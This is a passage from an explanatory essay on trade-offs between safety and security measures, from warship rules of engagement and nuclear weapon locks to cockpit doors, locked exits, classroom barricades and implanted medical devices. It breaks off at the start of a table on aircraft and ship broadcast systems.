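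Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, compared testimony from the ship's crew with the ship's data recordings. The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. Soon afterwards, a member of the ship's crew picked up an identification signal of a type that Iranian F-14 fighters used, and the crew labelled the airliner an F-14. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The airliner did not answer repeated radio warnings.

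Seven minutes and five seconds passed between detection and the decision to fire. The captain learned of the possible threat about four minutes before that decision, while he was directing the fight against the gunboats. He had less than a minute to make the final decision, as the aircraft came within about ten miles.

By then, a crew member was reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. The recordings show that it was climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed on the report without checking the altitude on the screen in front of him.

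The Vincennes crew completed every step in time but misidentified the aircraft. Requiring someone to confirm its altitude before the captain fired would have used up a few of the remaining seconds, but it might have exposed the mistake. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended such a check in his review of Fogarty's report. Patriot missile crews later faced a similar problem when they shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq.

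The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, given the other signs of danger and the lack of time. He considered the captain's decision reasonable and placed the main responsibility on Iran, partly for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. Both were American officers judging an American ship, and Fogarty notes that investigators lacked evidence that Iran could best provide, such as the airliner's flight recorder.

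The two incidents do not establish that strict rules caused the Stark's defeat or that looser rules caused the Vincennes to kill civilians. The Stark's rules allowed it to defend itself, and its crew faced a single aircraft in otherwise quiet conditions. The Vincennes was in the middle of a fight, and its crew had been warned of a possible Iranian attack that weekend. Its captain also held his fire when an officer asked to engage at 20 miles. The revised rules may have made him readier to shoot at nine or ten miles, but the investigation does not separate their influence from that of the other circumstances.

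The Navy's treatment of the two crews may have affected later captains as much as the wording of the rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*, the Stark's captain and weapons officer received reprimands and were to leave the service. In the Vincennes case, Crowe found no culpable conduct on board. Crist had issued a letter of censure to the officer who passed on the altitude report, but the defense secretary ordered him to withdraw it. The Stark's officers had neglected basic preparations, which helps explain the difference, but another captain could still easily conclude that holding fire was riskier for his career than firing too soon.

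### Weapons on US bases

The sentries in Beirut had rifles and ammunition. Most troops on bases inside the United States work unarmed, though military police and guards carry weapons.

Supporters of these limits point to accidents and suicides. More guns within reach mean more chances for an accidental shot, and most American service members who die by suicide use a gun. The same delay that is dangerous during an attack can prevent a suicide, because the crisis may pass before the person gets a weapon.

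Supporters of letting more service members carry guns point to attacks on military sites in the United States. In 2009, an Army psychiatrist killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas before police officers shot him. An armed person nearby might have stopped him sooner. In 2015, a gunman in Chattanooga, Tennessee, fatally shot four Marines and a sailor, even though a service member fired at him, according to the FBI. Arriving police may also struggle to tell an armed defender from the gunman, and the Fort Hood attacker was himself a soldier.

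After the Chattanooga attack, Congress told the Defense Department to create a process for letting more personnel carry weapons. A directive issued in November 2016 allowed commanders to let individuals carry their own guns on base for personal protection. Unlike a general right to carry, this approach lets a commander refuse someone who seems to be at risk. But it also puts fewer armed people on the base, so it is less likely that one of them will be close enough to respond in time.

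## Nuclear weapons that must never fire by accident and always fire on order

Unlike an empty rifle, which a guard can load in a few seconds, a nuclear weapon that will not fire when the president orders it may be useless. Doubts about whether it would fire are dangerous even before anyone gives the order, because deterrence depends on potential attackers expecting nuclear retaliation. If they came to believe that a surprise attack could leave the American arsenal unusable, they would have a strong reason to strike first in a crisis. But a single accidental explosion could destroy a city, and if leaders mistook it for an attack, it could start a nuclear war.

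The United States must be sure that its nuclear weapons will always be available when the president orders their use, and that they will never go off by accident or without permission. The political scientist Feaver (2017) called this the always/never dilemma in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his testimony to a Senate committee, and warned that measures for one goal can undermine the other. Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for the overall safety of American nuclear weapons, named its documentary on the subject *Always/Never*.

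A lock on a nuclear weapon is meant to prevent an accidental or unauthorised explosion, which is the target risk. The lock must also open when the president gives the order, so the countervailing risk is that a launch fails and that an enemy who expects this failure might attack. Because deterrence depends on what the enemy believes, a rumoured fault can invite an attack even if every weapon works.

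### How the safety devices work

Crews kept the nuclear core of early American bombs apart from the explosive that would compress it, and usually inserted it during the flight. Until the core was inserted, a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. According to *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012), however, the separate cores were hard to keep track of and exposed workers to more radiation, and nobody could insert one into a missile warhead in flight. In the late 1950s, designers began sealing the core inside the weapon. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) adds that sealed weapons needed less maintenance and were better suited to forces on alert. But the nuclear material now sat permanently beside the explosive, so safety came to depend on devices inside the weapon.

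The explosive around a weapon's core normally has to go off at several points almost simultaneously to squeeze the core evenly. A bullet or a fire would be more likely to set it off at a single point, so American weapons have to be "one-point safe". *Nuclear Surety*, a Department of Defense handbook chapter, defines the standard: if the explosive goes off at one point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. The ordinary explosive in a one-point-safe weapon can still kill people nearby and scatter plutonium.

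One-point safety limits how designers can build the core, and one early way to achieve it made weapons unreliable. The W47, a warhead for submarine missiles, had a neutron-absorbing wire in its core that a motor had to pull out before the weapon could explode. In the 1960s the laboratories found that the wire could turn brittle and then jam or break. A large share of the warheads would probably have been duds, and the laboratories had to rebuild them.

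Stray electricity could also set off a weapon by accident, so a barrier surrounds the parts that trigger the explosive. Switches called strong links control the openings in the barrier. Each lets current through only after it receives a particular pattern of long and short pulses, which lightning or damaged wiring is extremely unlikely to reproduce. A person has to enter the pattern for one of the two strong links. Sensors in the weapon often supply the pattern for the other once they detect the motion of a real flight.

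A hot enough fire would eventually ruin the strong links too, so designers add a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to explode but that fails in a fire long before the strong links do. Wolfgang compares the weak link to an ice cream bar and the strong link to a steel combination lock. Both kinds of link reduce the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion but make the weapon somewhat less reliable. The strong links have to open on order, perhaps after decades in storage, and a weak link that breaks too easily will leave a good weapon unable to explode.

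Insensitive high explosive is less likely than conventional explosive to detonate in a crash or fire and scatter plutonium. It is also heavier and bulkier, and the Department of Defense says that some weapons cannot use it and still meet their military requirements. A missile can carry only so much weight, so heavier warheads may reduce the number it can carry or shorten its range.

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. It protects against thieves, enemy soldiers and crews acting without orders. But it also slows authorized use and makes it depend on communications, since the code has to reach the crew, possibly after an attack has damaged the radio links.

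President Kennedy ordered these locks in 1962. The title of his order, reproduced in Interhack's *National Security Action Memorandum 160*, mentions only weapons in NATO. In *The secret code is 00000000*, Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has studied the locks' history, explains that Washington wanted to keep control of weapons in its allies' hands. The Pentagon also wanted to place small nuclear weapons near the West German border, where invading troops might overrun them within hours. The locks restricted firing, which made this placement less dangerous and let commanders keep the weapons closer to the likely battlefield.

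Before the locks were introduced, the safeguards could be crude. In *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014), a senior staff member from the Los Alamos laboratory recalls meeting an American soldier in West Germany in 1960, near German fighter-bombers loaded with American nuclear bombs. The staff member advised the soldier to shoot at the bombs if he ever feared that someone was about to misuse them.

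The two-person rule requires at least two screened and trained people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Each must be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step by the other. The rule reduces the risk from a single disloyal, confused or careless person. But it takes more staff, and one absence can stop the work.

### Three locks in a row

Suppose a weapon can fire only if all three of its locks open. Each lock has a 1% chance of opening in an accident and a 1% chance of staying shut when the president gives a genuine order. If the locks fail independently, an accident has a one in a million chance of opening all three (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). A genuine order has about a 97% chance of opening all three (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99), so the weapon fails to fire about 3% of the time.

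| Number of locks | Chance that an accident opens them all | Chance that the weapon fails on order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 3.0% |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 3.9% |

Each extra lock makes an accidental release 100 times less likely but disables about one more weapon in every 100. For a country with a large arsenal, the added safety far outweighs the lost weapons. If it fired 100 weapons with three locks each, about 97 would work, and the three failures would not give a sensible enemy a reason to attack.

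In 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the US military with the Atomic Energy Commission, set limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation. The chance must not exceed one in a million for each accident, or one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. Wolfgang explains that to verify that a single device met the one-in-a-million limit, engineers would have to test tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than anyone would ever build. They instead use two safety devices in a row, called strong links, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million.

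The multiplication is valid only if the locks fail independently. If one accident in 1,000 is a fire fierce enough to open all three locks, the chance of an accidental release is about one in 1,000 per accident, which is 1,000 times the result of the multiplication. A fourth lock that the same fire would open adds almost no protection, but it still fails shut 1% of the time. A weak link avoids this problem by disabling the weapon before the fire can open the locks.

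A 1961 accident showed how one event can defeat several safeguards. A B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. According to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Issues, 1957-1986* (2014), both were in the "safe" position, but the force of the crash set off mechanical actions inside them. One bomb's parachute opened, much as it would have in a real attack.

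The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) describes a memo in which Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, later analysed that bomb. The bomb had four safety mechanisms. One was not effective in the air, and the break-up of the plane disabled two more, which left a single low-voltage switch. If the four mechanisms had failed independently, each with a 1% chance, an accident would leave only one of them working about four times in a million. How close the bomb came to exploding depends on how likely the last switch was to fail, which we can't learn by counting the mechanisms that failed.

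Donnell says designers learned that an accident can mimic a real flight. A bomb falls in much the same way whether the crew released it or the plane broke up, so sensors that detect a fall cannot distinguish the two. This is why one strong link now needs a signal from a person.

Several weapons can also fail to fire on order for the same reason, such as a wrong code or a faulty batch of switches. If one fault disables all 100 weapons, a 3% failure rate means a 3% chance that the country cannot respond at all, which threatens deterrence far more than losing three weapons would. Coded locks are especially prone to this because many weapons may depend on one message from one headquarters.

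The accident record is reassuring but cannot confirm the official standard. Donnell counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused even a partial nuclear explosion. If each accident had carried a 9% chance of such an explosion, there would still have been about a 5% chance that none occurred. Some of the accidents involved bombs with no core in place, so they provide no evidence about the safety of sealed weapons. Confidence in a figure as low as one in a million therefore has to come from the engineering.

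### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

A coded lock protects a weapon only if the people who might misuse it lack the code. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman missile launch officer in the early 1970s, claimed that every crew knew theirs. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004), he says that Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the Air Force that ran the missiles, installed the locks but set them all to 00000000. Crews following the launch checklist had to check that nobody had dialled in any digit other than zero. When Blair told Robert McNamara, the defense secretary who had pressed for the locks in the 1960s, McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

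The military told Congress that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair (2015) replied by quoting the Air Force's manuals. According to the 1973 manual, the code switches would normally be set to eight zeros, and its launch checklist had no step for entering a code. The March 1978 manual included that step. Between the two manuals, according to SAC's official history for 1977, SAC removed the enabling code from the launch centres and fitted new panels that required a code sent with the launch order.

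Blair was a party to the dispute and chose the quotations, but they are specific enough for others to check. They strongly support his main point, that before 1977 crews did not need a code from outside to enable their missiles. They are less clear on whether the zeros were the code. According to the 1973 manual, turning a switch on the panel made a "secure code" available to the launch equipment, so the zeros may only have been the setting at which the panel released a code stored inside it. In that case the denial would be accurate about the digits but misleading about whether crews needed an outside code.

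SAC's motive is harder to establish. Blair says SAC worried less about an unauthorised launch than about the locks interfering with a wartime order, but he cites no document to support this. Bellovin finds it plausible because the Pentagon was very worried that locks or procedures might malfunction. *When your security is too secure* (Bellovin, 2025) adds that there was also a political motive, since senior generals disliked Kennedy and took his order as a sign that he distrusted them.

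Blair also gave two accounts of why SAC finally changed the panels. In 2004 he emphasised his own warnings that terrorists might seize a launch centre. In 2015 he wrote that SAC wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, so it planned to let one of the two officers on duty sleep and needed a technical safeguard to make up for relaxing the two-person rule. SAC's history supports the later account, though the warnings may have helped.

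According to Blair, crews had been sleeping on duty all along. To launch, officers also had to turn two keys, several metres apart, within a few seconds. Bellovin has read that officers worked out how one person could turn both, by fastening a spoon to one key and pulling it with a string. This account is second-hand, but it fits what Feaver calls the paradox of control. The more tightly commanders restrict their subordinates, the more reason the subordinates have to find work-arounds, which the commanders may not know about. An analyst who counted the code and the second officer as two independent safeguards would have badly overestimated the protection.

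Today the codes come from outside the launch centre, and Air Force Global Strike Command says the two-person crew must also cast "launch votes" before a missile can leave its silo.

### Bombers kept in the air

In other cases, the military made accidents more likely by protecting its weapons from attack. Bombers parked at an airfield are an easy target for a surprise attack, so during the 1960s the United States kept some B-52s in the air around the clock with nuclear bombs on board, as Arms Control Wonk (2013) recounts. An enemy could not destroy these planes on the ground, but each hour of flight added to the risk of a crash.

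On 17 January 1966, a B-52 collided with a tanker plane while refuelling above Palomares, Spain, and seven of the 11 people on the two planes died. The bomber carried four nuclear weapons. Searchers found one intact on the ground and recovered another from the sea almost three months later. The explosive in the other two went off when they hit the ground and scattered radioactive material. The United States removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and plants. One-point safety is meant to prevent a nuclear explosion in such an accident, and none occurred.

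On 21 January 1968, another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule air base in Greenland. Six of the seven crew members survived. Fire destroyed all four of the plane's nuclear weapons and contaminated the ice. Cleanup crews spent four months removing about 237,000 cubic feet of ice, snow, water and wreckage. According to Wolfgang, the two crashes were the only American accidents that spread nuclear material widely. The military ended the flights the day after the Thule crash.

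The Soviet Union did not attack during those years, and nobody can tell whether the flights helped to prevent an attack. The argument for them was strongest when the United States relied mainly on bombers. By the late 1960s it also had about 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos, as well as missiles on submarines, so an enemy could no longer escape retaliation by destroying airfields. The flights therefore added less to deterrence than before, but any of them could still end in a crash.

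The military could also have made the bombs safer or stopped flying the least safe ones. Jones wrote that the type of bomb dropped at Goldsboro was not safe enough for airborne alert. Blair (2014), reviewing the journalist Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, agrees with him that the perceived need for ready weapons overrode safety concerns. The flights continued for seven years after Goldsboro, which is consistent with that judgement.

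Missiles in silos present a similar problem. They cannot move, so to save them from an attack, the president might have to launch them before the enemy's warheads land, relying on a warning that could be false. The National Security Archive (2019) quotes George W. Bush as saying, when he was a presidential candidate, that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create "unacceptable risks of accidental or unauthorized launch". *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) proposes giving the president the option to delay a response. A delay leaves time to discover a false alarm, but the threat of a delayed response deters an attack only if enough weapons, and someone able to order their use, would survive it.

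### If the president cannot give the order

An enemy could try to prevent retaliation by killing the president and cutting communications, which strategists call decapitation. The missiles might survive intact, but their crews would never receive a launch order or the codes. Strict central control makes such an attack more tempting, because a few strikes might disable the whole arsenal.

One answer is to authorize commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they come under attack and cannot reach the president. President Eisenhower gave some senior commanders such authority in the late 1950s. An enemy then gains much less by attacking the capital. But if the weapons have coded locks, commanders can't use this authority unless someone at their level holds the codes.

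Delegating launch authority has the opposite effect to adding locks in a row, because it makes a failure to launch less likely and a wrongful launch more likely. Suppose that any one of three commanders can launch, and that each has a 1% chance of failing to act when he should and a 1% chance of launching when he should not. If they act independently, the chance that all three fail to act is one in a million, but the chance that at least one launches wrongly is about 3%. A 3% rate of duds only slightly weakens a large arsenal, but a 3% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake would be intolerable. The commanders' failures may also not be independent, since the attack that kills the president may kill them too, and one false report could mislead all three.

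A government can limit the danger by keeping authority and codes at the top in peacetime and passing them down only in a crisis. But commanders would then receive them when they are most likely to be frightened or misinformed. Arceneaux argues that states endanger stability between the two sides when they delegate the ability to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis. Similarly, according to War on the Rocks, once a president has released some weapons for a limited nuclear strike, the danger of an unauthorised launch grows just when leaders most need to stop the fighting from spreading.

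A fully automatic system would remove the need for a surviving commander. Feaver says this has been technically possible for decades, but every generation of American leaders has considered it extremely foolish, because people can catch errors as well as make them. He would rather give the president more time to decide, as a longer approach road does for a sentry. Better missile defences could reduce the pressure to respond at once, and stronger communications could keep the president in touch with advisers during an attack. Both are expensive, but neither adds a lock that could fail and block an ordered launch, or another person who could launch by mistake.

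## Locks and doors that shut out one danger and trap people with another

A locked door stops everyone who lacks the means to open it, whether a burglar, a firefighter or someone inside trying to get out. Whoever fits the lock usually assumes the danger will come from outside. If it starts inside, the lock delays escape and rescue, and a stronger lock delays them longer.

Locks that open in an emergency are less secure, because attackers can imitate the emergency. Engineers tell the story of a European luxury car whose doors unlocked after a rollover so that people could get out. The car detected a rollover by the weight on its roof, and thieves learned to unlock the doors by jumping on it.

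### The cockpit door

After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, regulators required airlines to fit reinforced cockpit doors. International rules require that the door resist gunfire, grenade fragments and forced entry, and that either pilot be able to lock and unlock it from their seat. The *Final Report* (2016) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, describes how the lock worked on the Airbus A320 that crashed as Germanwings Flight 9525.

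A crew member in the cabin enters a code on a keypad, which sounds a buzzer in the cockpit. Whether the door then unlocks depends on the code and on what the pilot does with a switch.

| Pilot's response | Normal code | Emergency code |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The door stays locked | After 15 seconds, the door unlocks for 5 seconds |
| UNLOCK | The door unlocks | The door unlocks |
| LOCK | The door stays locked and the keypad goes dead for 5 minutes | The same |

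The emergency code is meant for cases where a pilot has collapsed. A conscious pilot can always refuse entry, because a hijacker might force a flight attendant to reveal the code. Critics raised this danger in a Euronews report (2015). The design therefore relies on pilots using LOCK only to keep attackers out.

On 24 March 2015, Flight 9525 was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf when the captain left the cockpit. Within half a minute of the door closing, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. About four minutes after the captain left, someone used the keypad to ask for entry. Over the next six and a half minutes, people outside called on the intercom four times, knocked, and finally struck the door violently. The co-pilot did not answer them or the air traffic controllers. The plane hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

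The cockpit recorder picked up only a one-second buzz during the descent, not the 15-second signal that follows an emergency code. Either nobody entered that code, or the co-pilot had already disabled the keypad by selecting LOCK. The code could not have helped as long as he was willing to use the switch, since each press disables the keypad for another five minutes.

The post-2001 cockpit door rules covered a pilot who fell unconscious, but regulators had not fully considered that a pilot might himself be the threat. The BEA concluded that a door cannot address a risk that could come from either side of it.

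A locked cockpit door can protect a flight or endanger it, depending on who is locked out. In 2013 a captain in southern Africa flew a Mozambican airliner into the ground while someone knocked on the cockpit door, and 33 people died. In 2012 a JetBlue captain who had become incoherent left the cockpit and tried to get back in, but the locked door kept him out and the co-pilot landed safely. Getting back in doesn't always save the plane. On an EgyptAir flight in 1999, before cockpit doors were reinforced, the captain returned and fought for the controls, but all 217 people on board died.

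### Were the doors worth it?

The Mozambican and Germanwings crashes killed 183 people. If the locks caused all of those deaths, that is about 8 deaths a year since 2003, when the doors became standard. The September 2001 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. At that rate, the doors save lives overall if they prevent an attack on that scale more than once every 370 years or so, or the loss of a 150-seat airliner more than once every 19 years or so.

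The true death toll could be higher, since nobody knows why Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 vanished in 2014 with 239 people on board. It is also unclear how many attacks the doors have prevented, because airports tightened their screening and passengers became readier to fight hijackers at about the same time. Still, the doors would have to prevent large attacks only rarely to break even, so they look worthwhile. BEA also judged attacks from the cabin to be the greater threat, though it did not publish a calculation.

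For that reason it recommended no change to the door. It considered fingerprint readers, a key that a pilot would carry when leaving the cockpit, and moving the door back so the toilet would be inside the secure area. It objected that these designs would either weaken security or add cost with little security benefit. For example, a hijacker could take the key from the pilot. Moving the door would avoid that problem, but passengers would lose a toilet.

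Instead, the investigators focused on keeping dangerously ill pilots from flying. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor had diagnosed a possible psychosis in the co-pilot and recommended hospital treatment. None of his doctors told the authorities. Under German law, doctors could face up to a year in prison for breaking confidentiality, and the exception for imminent danger was vague. Confidentiality also has a safety benefit, because it encourages people to seek treatment.

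The co-pilot probably feared losing his licence. Most European countries grounded pilots with depression, and the investigators found evidence that some refused medication or took it secretly so they could keep flying. A strict medical rule can therefore leave untreated pilots in the cockpit. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States allow pilots to fly on certain antidepressants under close supervision. Studies cited in the report suggest that this improves safety.

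### The two-person rule

Airlines can also have a flight attendant enter the cockpit whenever one of the two pilots leaves. Some airlines required this before the crash, but Germanwings' owner, Lufthansa, did not, Euronews reported. Three days after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or take equivalent precautions.

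A second person in the cockpit can open the door if the pilot collapses, and their presence may interrupt a suicidal pilot's plan. But they may not be able to overpower the pilot. In Japan in 1982 and Morocco in 1994, captains deliberately crashed airliners while their co-pilots sat beside them.

The rule also gives more people access to the cockpit, and one of them could be an attacker. In 2015, an EASA task force looked for such incidents and found no reports of any, even though airlines in many countries had long followed the rule. Unions for pilots and flight attendants in Germany still suggested abolishing it. *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016), a position paper from the European pilots' association ECA, objected that the recommendation to adopt the rule did not follow from a thorough risk assessment and that the Germanwings crash was an extremely rare event.

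In July 2016, EASA relaxed its advice to keep two people in the cockpit and let each airline decide after assessing its own risks. Airlines were also to look at psychological screening and support for their crews, according to AirlineGeeks' *EASA Releases New Advisory On Minimum Cockpit Occupancy*. Claros (2016), in *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy*, a note for flight operators, called the new guidance "kind of loose". German airlines dropped the two-person rule in 2017.

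EASA reversed its position in May 2026. Its *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) again recommends having two people in the cockpit at all times, though this is not mandatory and an airline can use other measures if it shows they are equally safe. The agency says experience in countries such as the United States, China and Japan has not revealed new risks greater than that of a pilot being locked out.

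The agency is now mainly concerned that a pilot could collapse while alone in the cockpit. In February 2024, a Lufthansa co-pilot lost consciousness while the captain was in the toilet, and the plane flew for about ten minutes with nobody in control. The captain eventually used the emergency code, and the co-pilot recovered enough to open the door. A flight attendant in the cockpit could have opened it much sooner.

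The new advice is also meant to limit the rule's side effects. The flight attendant should have at least a year's experience with the airline, must not sit in a pilot's seat, and should not be the senior attendant, who may have to manage an emergency in the cabin.

### Locked exits

Employers have often locked exits to stop theft. In 1911, a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 people, many of them trapped behind a locked door to a staircase. A century later, more than 250 workers died in a fire at a Karachi garment factory with locked exits and barred windows. A Pakistani court found that the Karachi fire was arson, so the locks made a deliberate attack deadlier.

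American fire codes generally require people to be able to open an exit door from the inside without a key, a tool or special knowledge. The door can still be locked against people outside. Shops and theatres meet both needs with a bar that opens the door when someone pushes it.

Shop owners worry about thieves leaving with goods, and dementia wards have patients who may wander into traffic. Codes allow some such buildings to use delayed-exit locks. When someone pushes the bar, an alarm sounds and the door opens after 15 seconds, or 30 if the authorities approve, which gives staff time to reach it. The lock must release at once if the fire alarm or sprinklers go off or the power fails.

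The delay therefore matters mainly when a fire has not yet been detected or when people are fleeing another danger, such as a gunman. Thieves can also exploit the automatic release. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) notes that an intruder can set off a fire alarm to disengage a safety lock.

### Classroom barricades

After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in 2012, companies began selling devices that wedge or bolt a classroom door shut from the inside. They are cheap and quick to use, and some classroom doors lock only from the corridor, where a teacher would be exposed to a gunman. Barricades can keep a gunman out, as one did during the 2007 shooting at Virginia Tech, when students in one classroom held a table against the door.

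He had also chained the building's main doors shut, which delayed the police. In 2006, another gunman barricaded himself inside an Amish school in Pennsylvania and killed five girls. Fire officials worry that a device made to keep attackers out could help an attacker trap victims inside. They also worry that a frightened child might be unable to remove it in a fire, or that a teacher who needed help might be unable to let rescuers in. In 2015, Ohio's legislature allowed the devices despite opposition from the state's building standards board.

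School fires are far more common than school shootings but kill fewer people. American fire departments answer roughly 3,000 calls a year to fires in school buildings, which kill about one person a year on average. The FBI counted 27 active-shooter attacks in schools below college level from 2000 to 2013. These attacks killed 57 people, or about four a year.

School fire deaths are rare partly because pupils practise leaving through doors that open freely, so the low number of deaths can't settle whether classrooms should have door barricades. In 1958, before many schools had sprinklers and modern alarms, one school fire in Chicago killed 95 people. Teachers would use a barricade only during a lockdown, and an accidental fire would seldom start during one, but an attacker can cause both at once. During the 2018 shooting in Parkland, Florida, the gunfire set off the fire alarm, and some students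 went into the corridors.

Whenever a barricade is in a classroom, someone could use it to trap a pupil, and nobody has a good count of how often that happens. An ordinary lock avoids most of this danger if a teacher can secure it from inside the classroom, it opens from inside with one turn of the handle, and staff can open it from the corridor with a key. The commission that investigated Sandy Hook reported that no active shooter was known to have broken through a locked classroom door. The lock costs more than a wedge, which matters to a school with hundreds of doors.

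Rescuers may not get a key in time. In 2022, police in Uvalde, Texas, waited more than an hour to enter a classroom where a gunman had shot children, and they spent part of that time looking for keys. State investigators later concluded that the door was probably unlocked and that nobody had tried it.

### Implanted medical devices

An implanted defibrillator shocks the heart when its rhythm becomes dangerous, and doctors adjust the device by radio. In 2008, American computer scientists and a cardiologist showed in a laboratory that they could use their own radio equipment to change one model's settings and make it deliver a shock.

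A secret key held by the patient's clinic would block such an attack. But if the patient collapsed on holiday, an emergency doctor without the key could not read the device or change its settings. On many models the doctor could still suspend the shocks by holding a magnet over the patient's chest, but this would not correct the settings.

Researchers have proposed several ways to let strangers in only when they are beside the patient:

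- The implant can measure how long a sound signal takes to travel and accept commands only from equipment a few centimetres away.
- The doctor's equipment can measure the heartbeat by touching the skin, and the implant can check that it matches its own reading.
- The patient can wear a bracelet that blocks unknown equipment, which a doctor removes in an emergency.

Each method relies on physical access instead of a secret that a doctor may not have. An emergency doctor nearly always has physical access, while a remote attacker does not. But someone pressed against the patient on a crowded train might still pass the distance test, and a patient may forget the bracelet. Requiring touch makes a covert attack harder, but a poor heartbeat reading could then lock out the doctor. Hospital record systems face a similar problem and often let staff override access limits in an emergency.

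Attacks on medical implants appear to be very rare. In 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration approved a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers, although it knew of no patient harmed by a hacker. Based on earlier updates, the manufacturer expected the update to make about 0.003% of devices stop working completely, or about 14 pacemakers if every patient had it. Clinics could reduce the harm by keeping backup equipment ready.

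### Analysing both risks together

Safety engineers usually study accidents while security engineers study attacks, so each group can add a measure that undermines the other's work. Kolb and colleagues use four possible relations between safety and security to compare 14 methods for analysing the two together.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependence | One depends on the other | An emergency shut-off protects workers only if hackers cannot disable it |
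| Reinforcement | One strengthens the other | A code that reveals tampering with a message also reveals accidental errors |
| Antagonism | They conflict | A locked exit stops burglars but traps people in a fire |
| Independence | Neither affects the other | A spare pump guards against breakdowns but has the same weakness to hackers |

Many of the methods combine two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts with an accident and works back through the failures that could cause it, while an attack tree does the same for an attacker's steps. In both, an AND gate means every listed event must happen, and an OR gate means one is enough. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) shows how to join them. If an intruder could cause a server fault by changing the server's settings, the analyst attaches the attack tree for that intrusion to the fault tree at the server fault.

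For a single door, the trees reduce to two lines:

Trapped in fire = fire AND door locked

Burglar enters = burglary attempt AND (door unlocked OR burglar forces lock)

A locked door lowers the risk from burglars but raises the risk from fire, because it can trap people inside. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a building has a 0.1% chance each year of a fire with people inside and a 5% chance of an attempted burglary, and that a burglar can force the lock one time in five.

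| Door | Trapped in a fire | Burglar enters | Either happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked from both sides | 0.1% | 1% | 1.1% |
| Unlocked | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Locked from outside, opens freely from inside | 0% | 1% | 1% |

An analyst who compared only the first two doors, using the last column, would lock the door and accept a risk of death to prevent some thefts. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) similarly warns against merging safety and security into one measure, because the result may not reflect the system's actual vulnerability. The third door removes the conflict by treating entry and exit separately. The cockpit door could not do this because the threat could be on either side.

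Analysts also calculate an OR gate differently when there is an attacker. Suppose a burglar has a 20% chance of forcing the lock and a 10% chance of forcing a window. If these were independent accidental failures, the chance of at least one would be 28%. In an attack tree, analysts usually assume that the burglar picks the better route, which gives 20%. A burglar with time to try both would have a higher chance, so the analyst has to decide how persistent the burglar is likely to be.

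Kolb and colleagues found that none of the methods they examined introduced new measures for trade-offs between safety and security, and that researchers still poorly understood how the two interact. The systematic review *From antagonisms to synergies* found that studies concentrate on cases where safety and security harm each other and seldom examine cases where they help each other, so the research may make conflict look more common than it is.

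Joint analysis can be useful even without a precise calculation. In one example, security engineers wanted a crew to enter a password before changing an engine's mode. Safety engineers realised that the crew might have to do this under great stress, and that a failed login could endanger them. They proposed locking the room with the controls instead, so that the crew would prove their identity earlier, when they were calmer. Nobody could tell afterwards which person in the room had changed the engine's mode, but the security engineers considered that acceptable.

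## Safety signals that attackers can also read

Aircraft and ships avoid collisions partly by broadcasting their identity, position and direction of travel by radio. Anyone in range can receive these broadcasts, including people who want to attack them. A rule that requires the broadcasts therefore lowers the risk of collision but may raise the risk of attack.

Encryption would not easily solve the problem, because a pilot needs to see every aircraft nearby, including those of strangers and foreign airlines. A secret key would have to be in so many cockpits that it would probably leak.

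### What aircraft and ships transmit

Aircraft use a system called Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B). Its transmitter, ADS-B Out, sends the aircraft's position to ground stations and other aircraft. Its receiver, ADS-B In, shows pilots the traffic around them. Since 2020, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required most aircraft in busy American airspace to carry the transmitter, but not the receiver. Larger ships carry a similar system, the Automatic Identification System (AIS).

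| | ADS-B Out | AIS |
|---|---|---|
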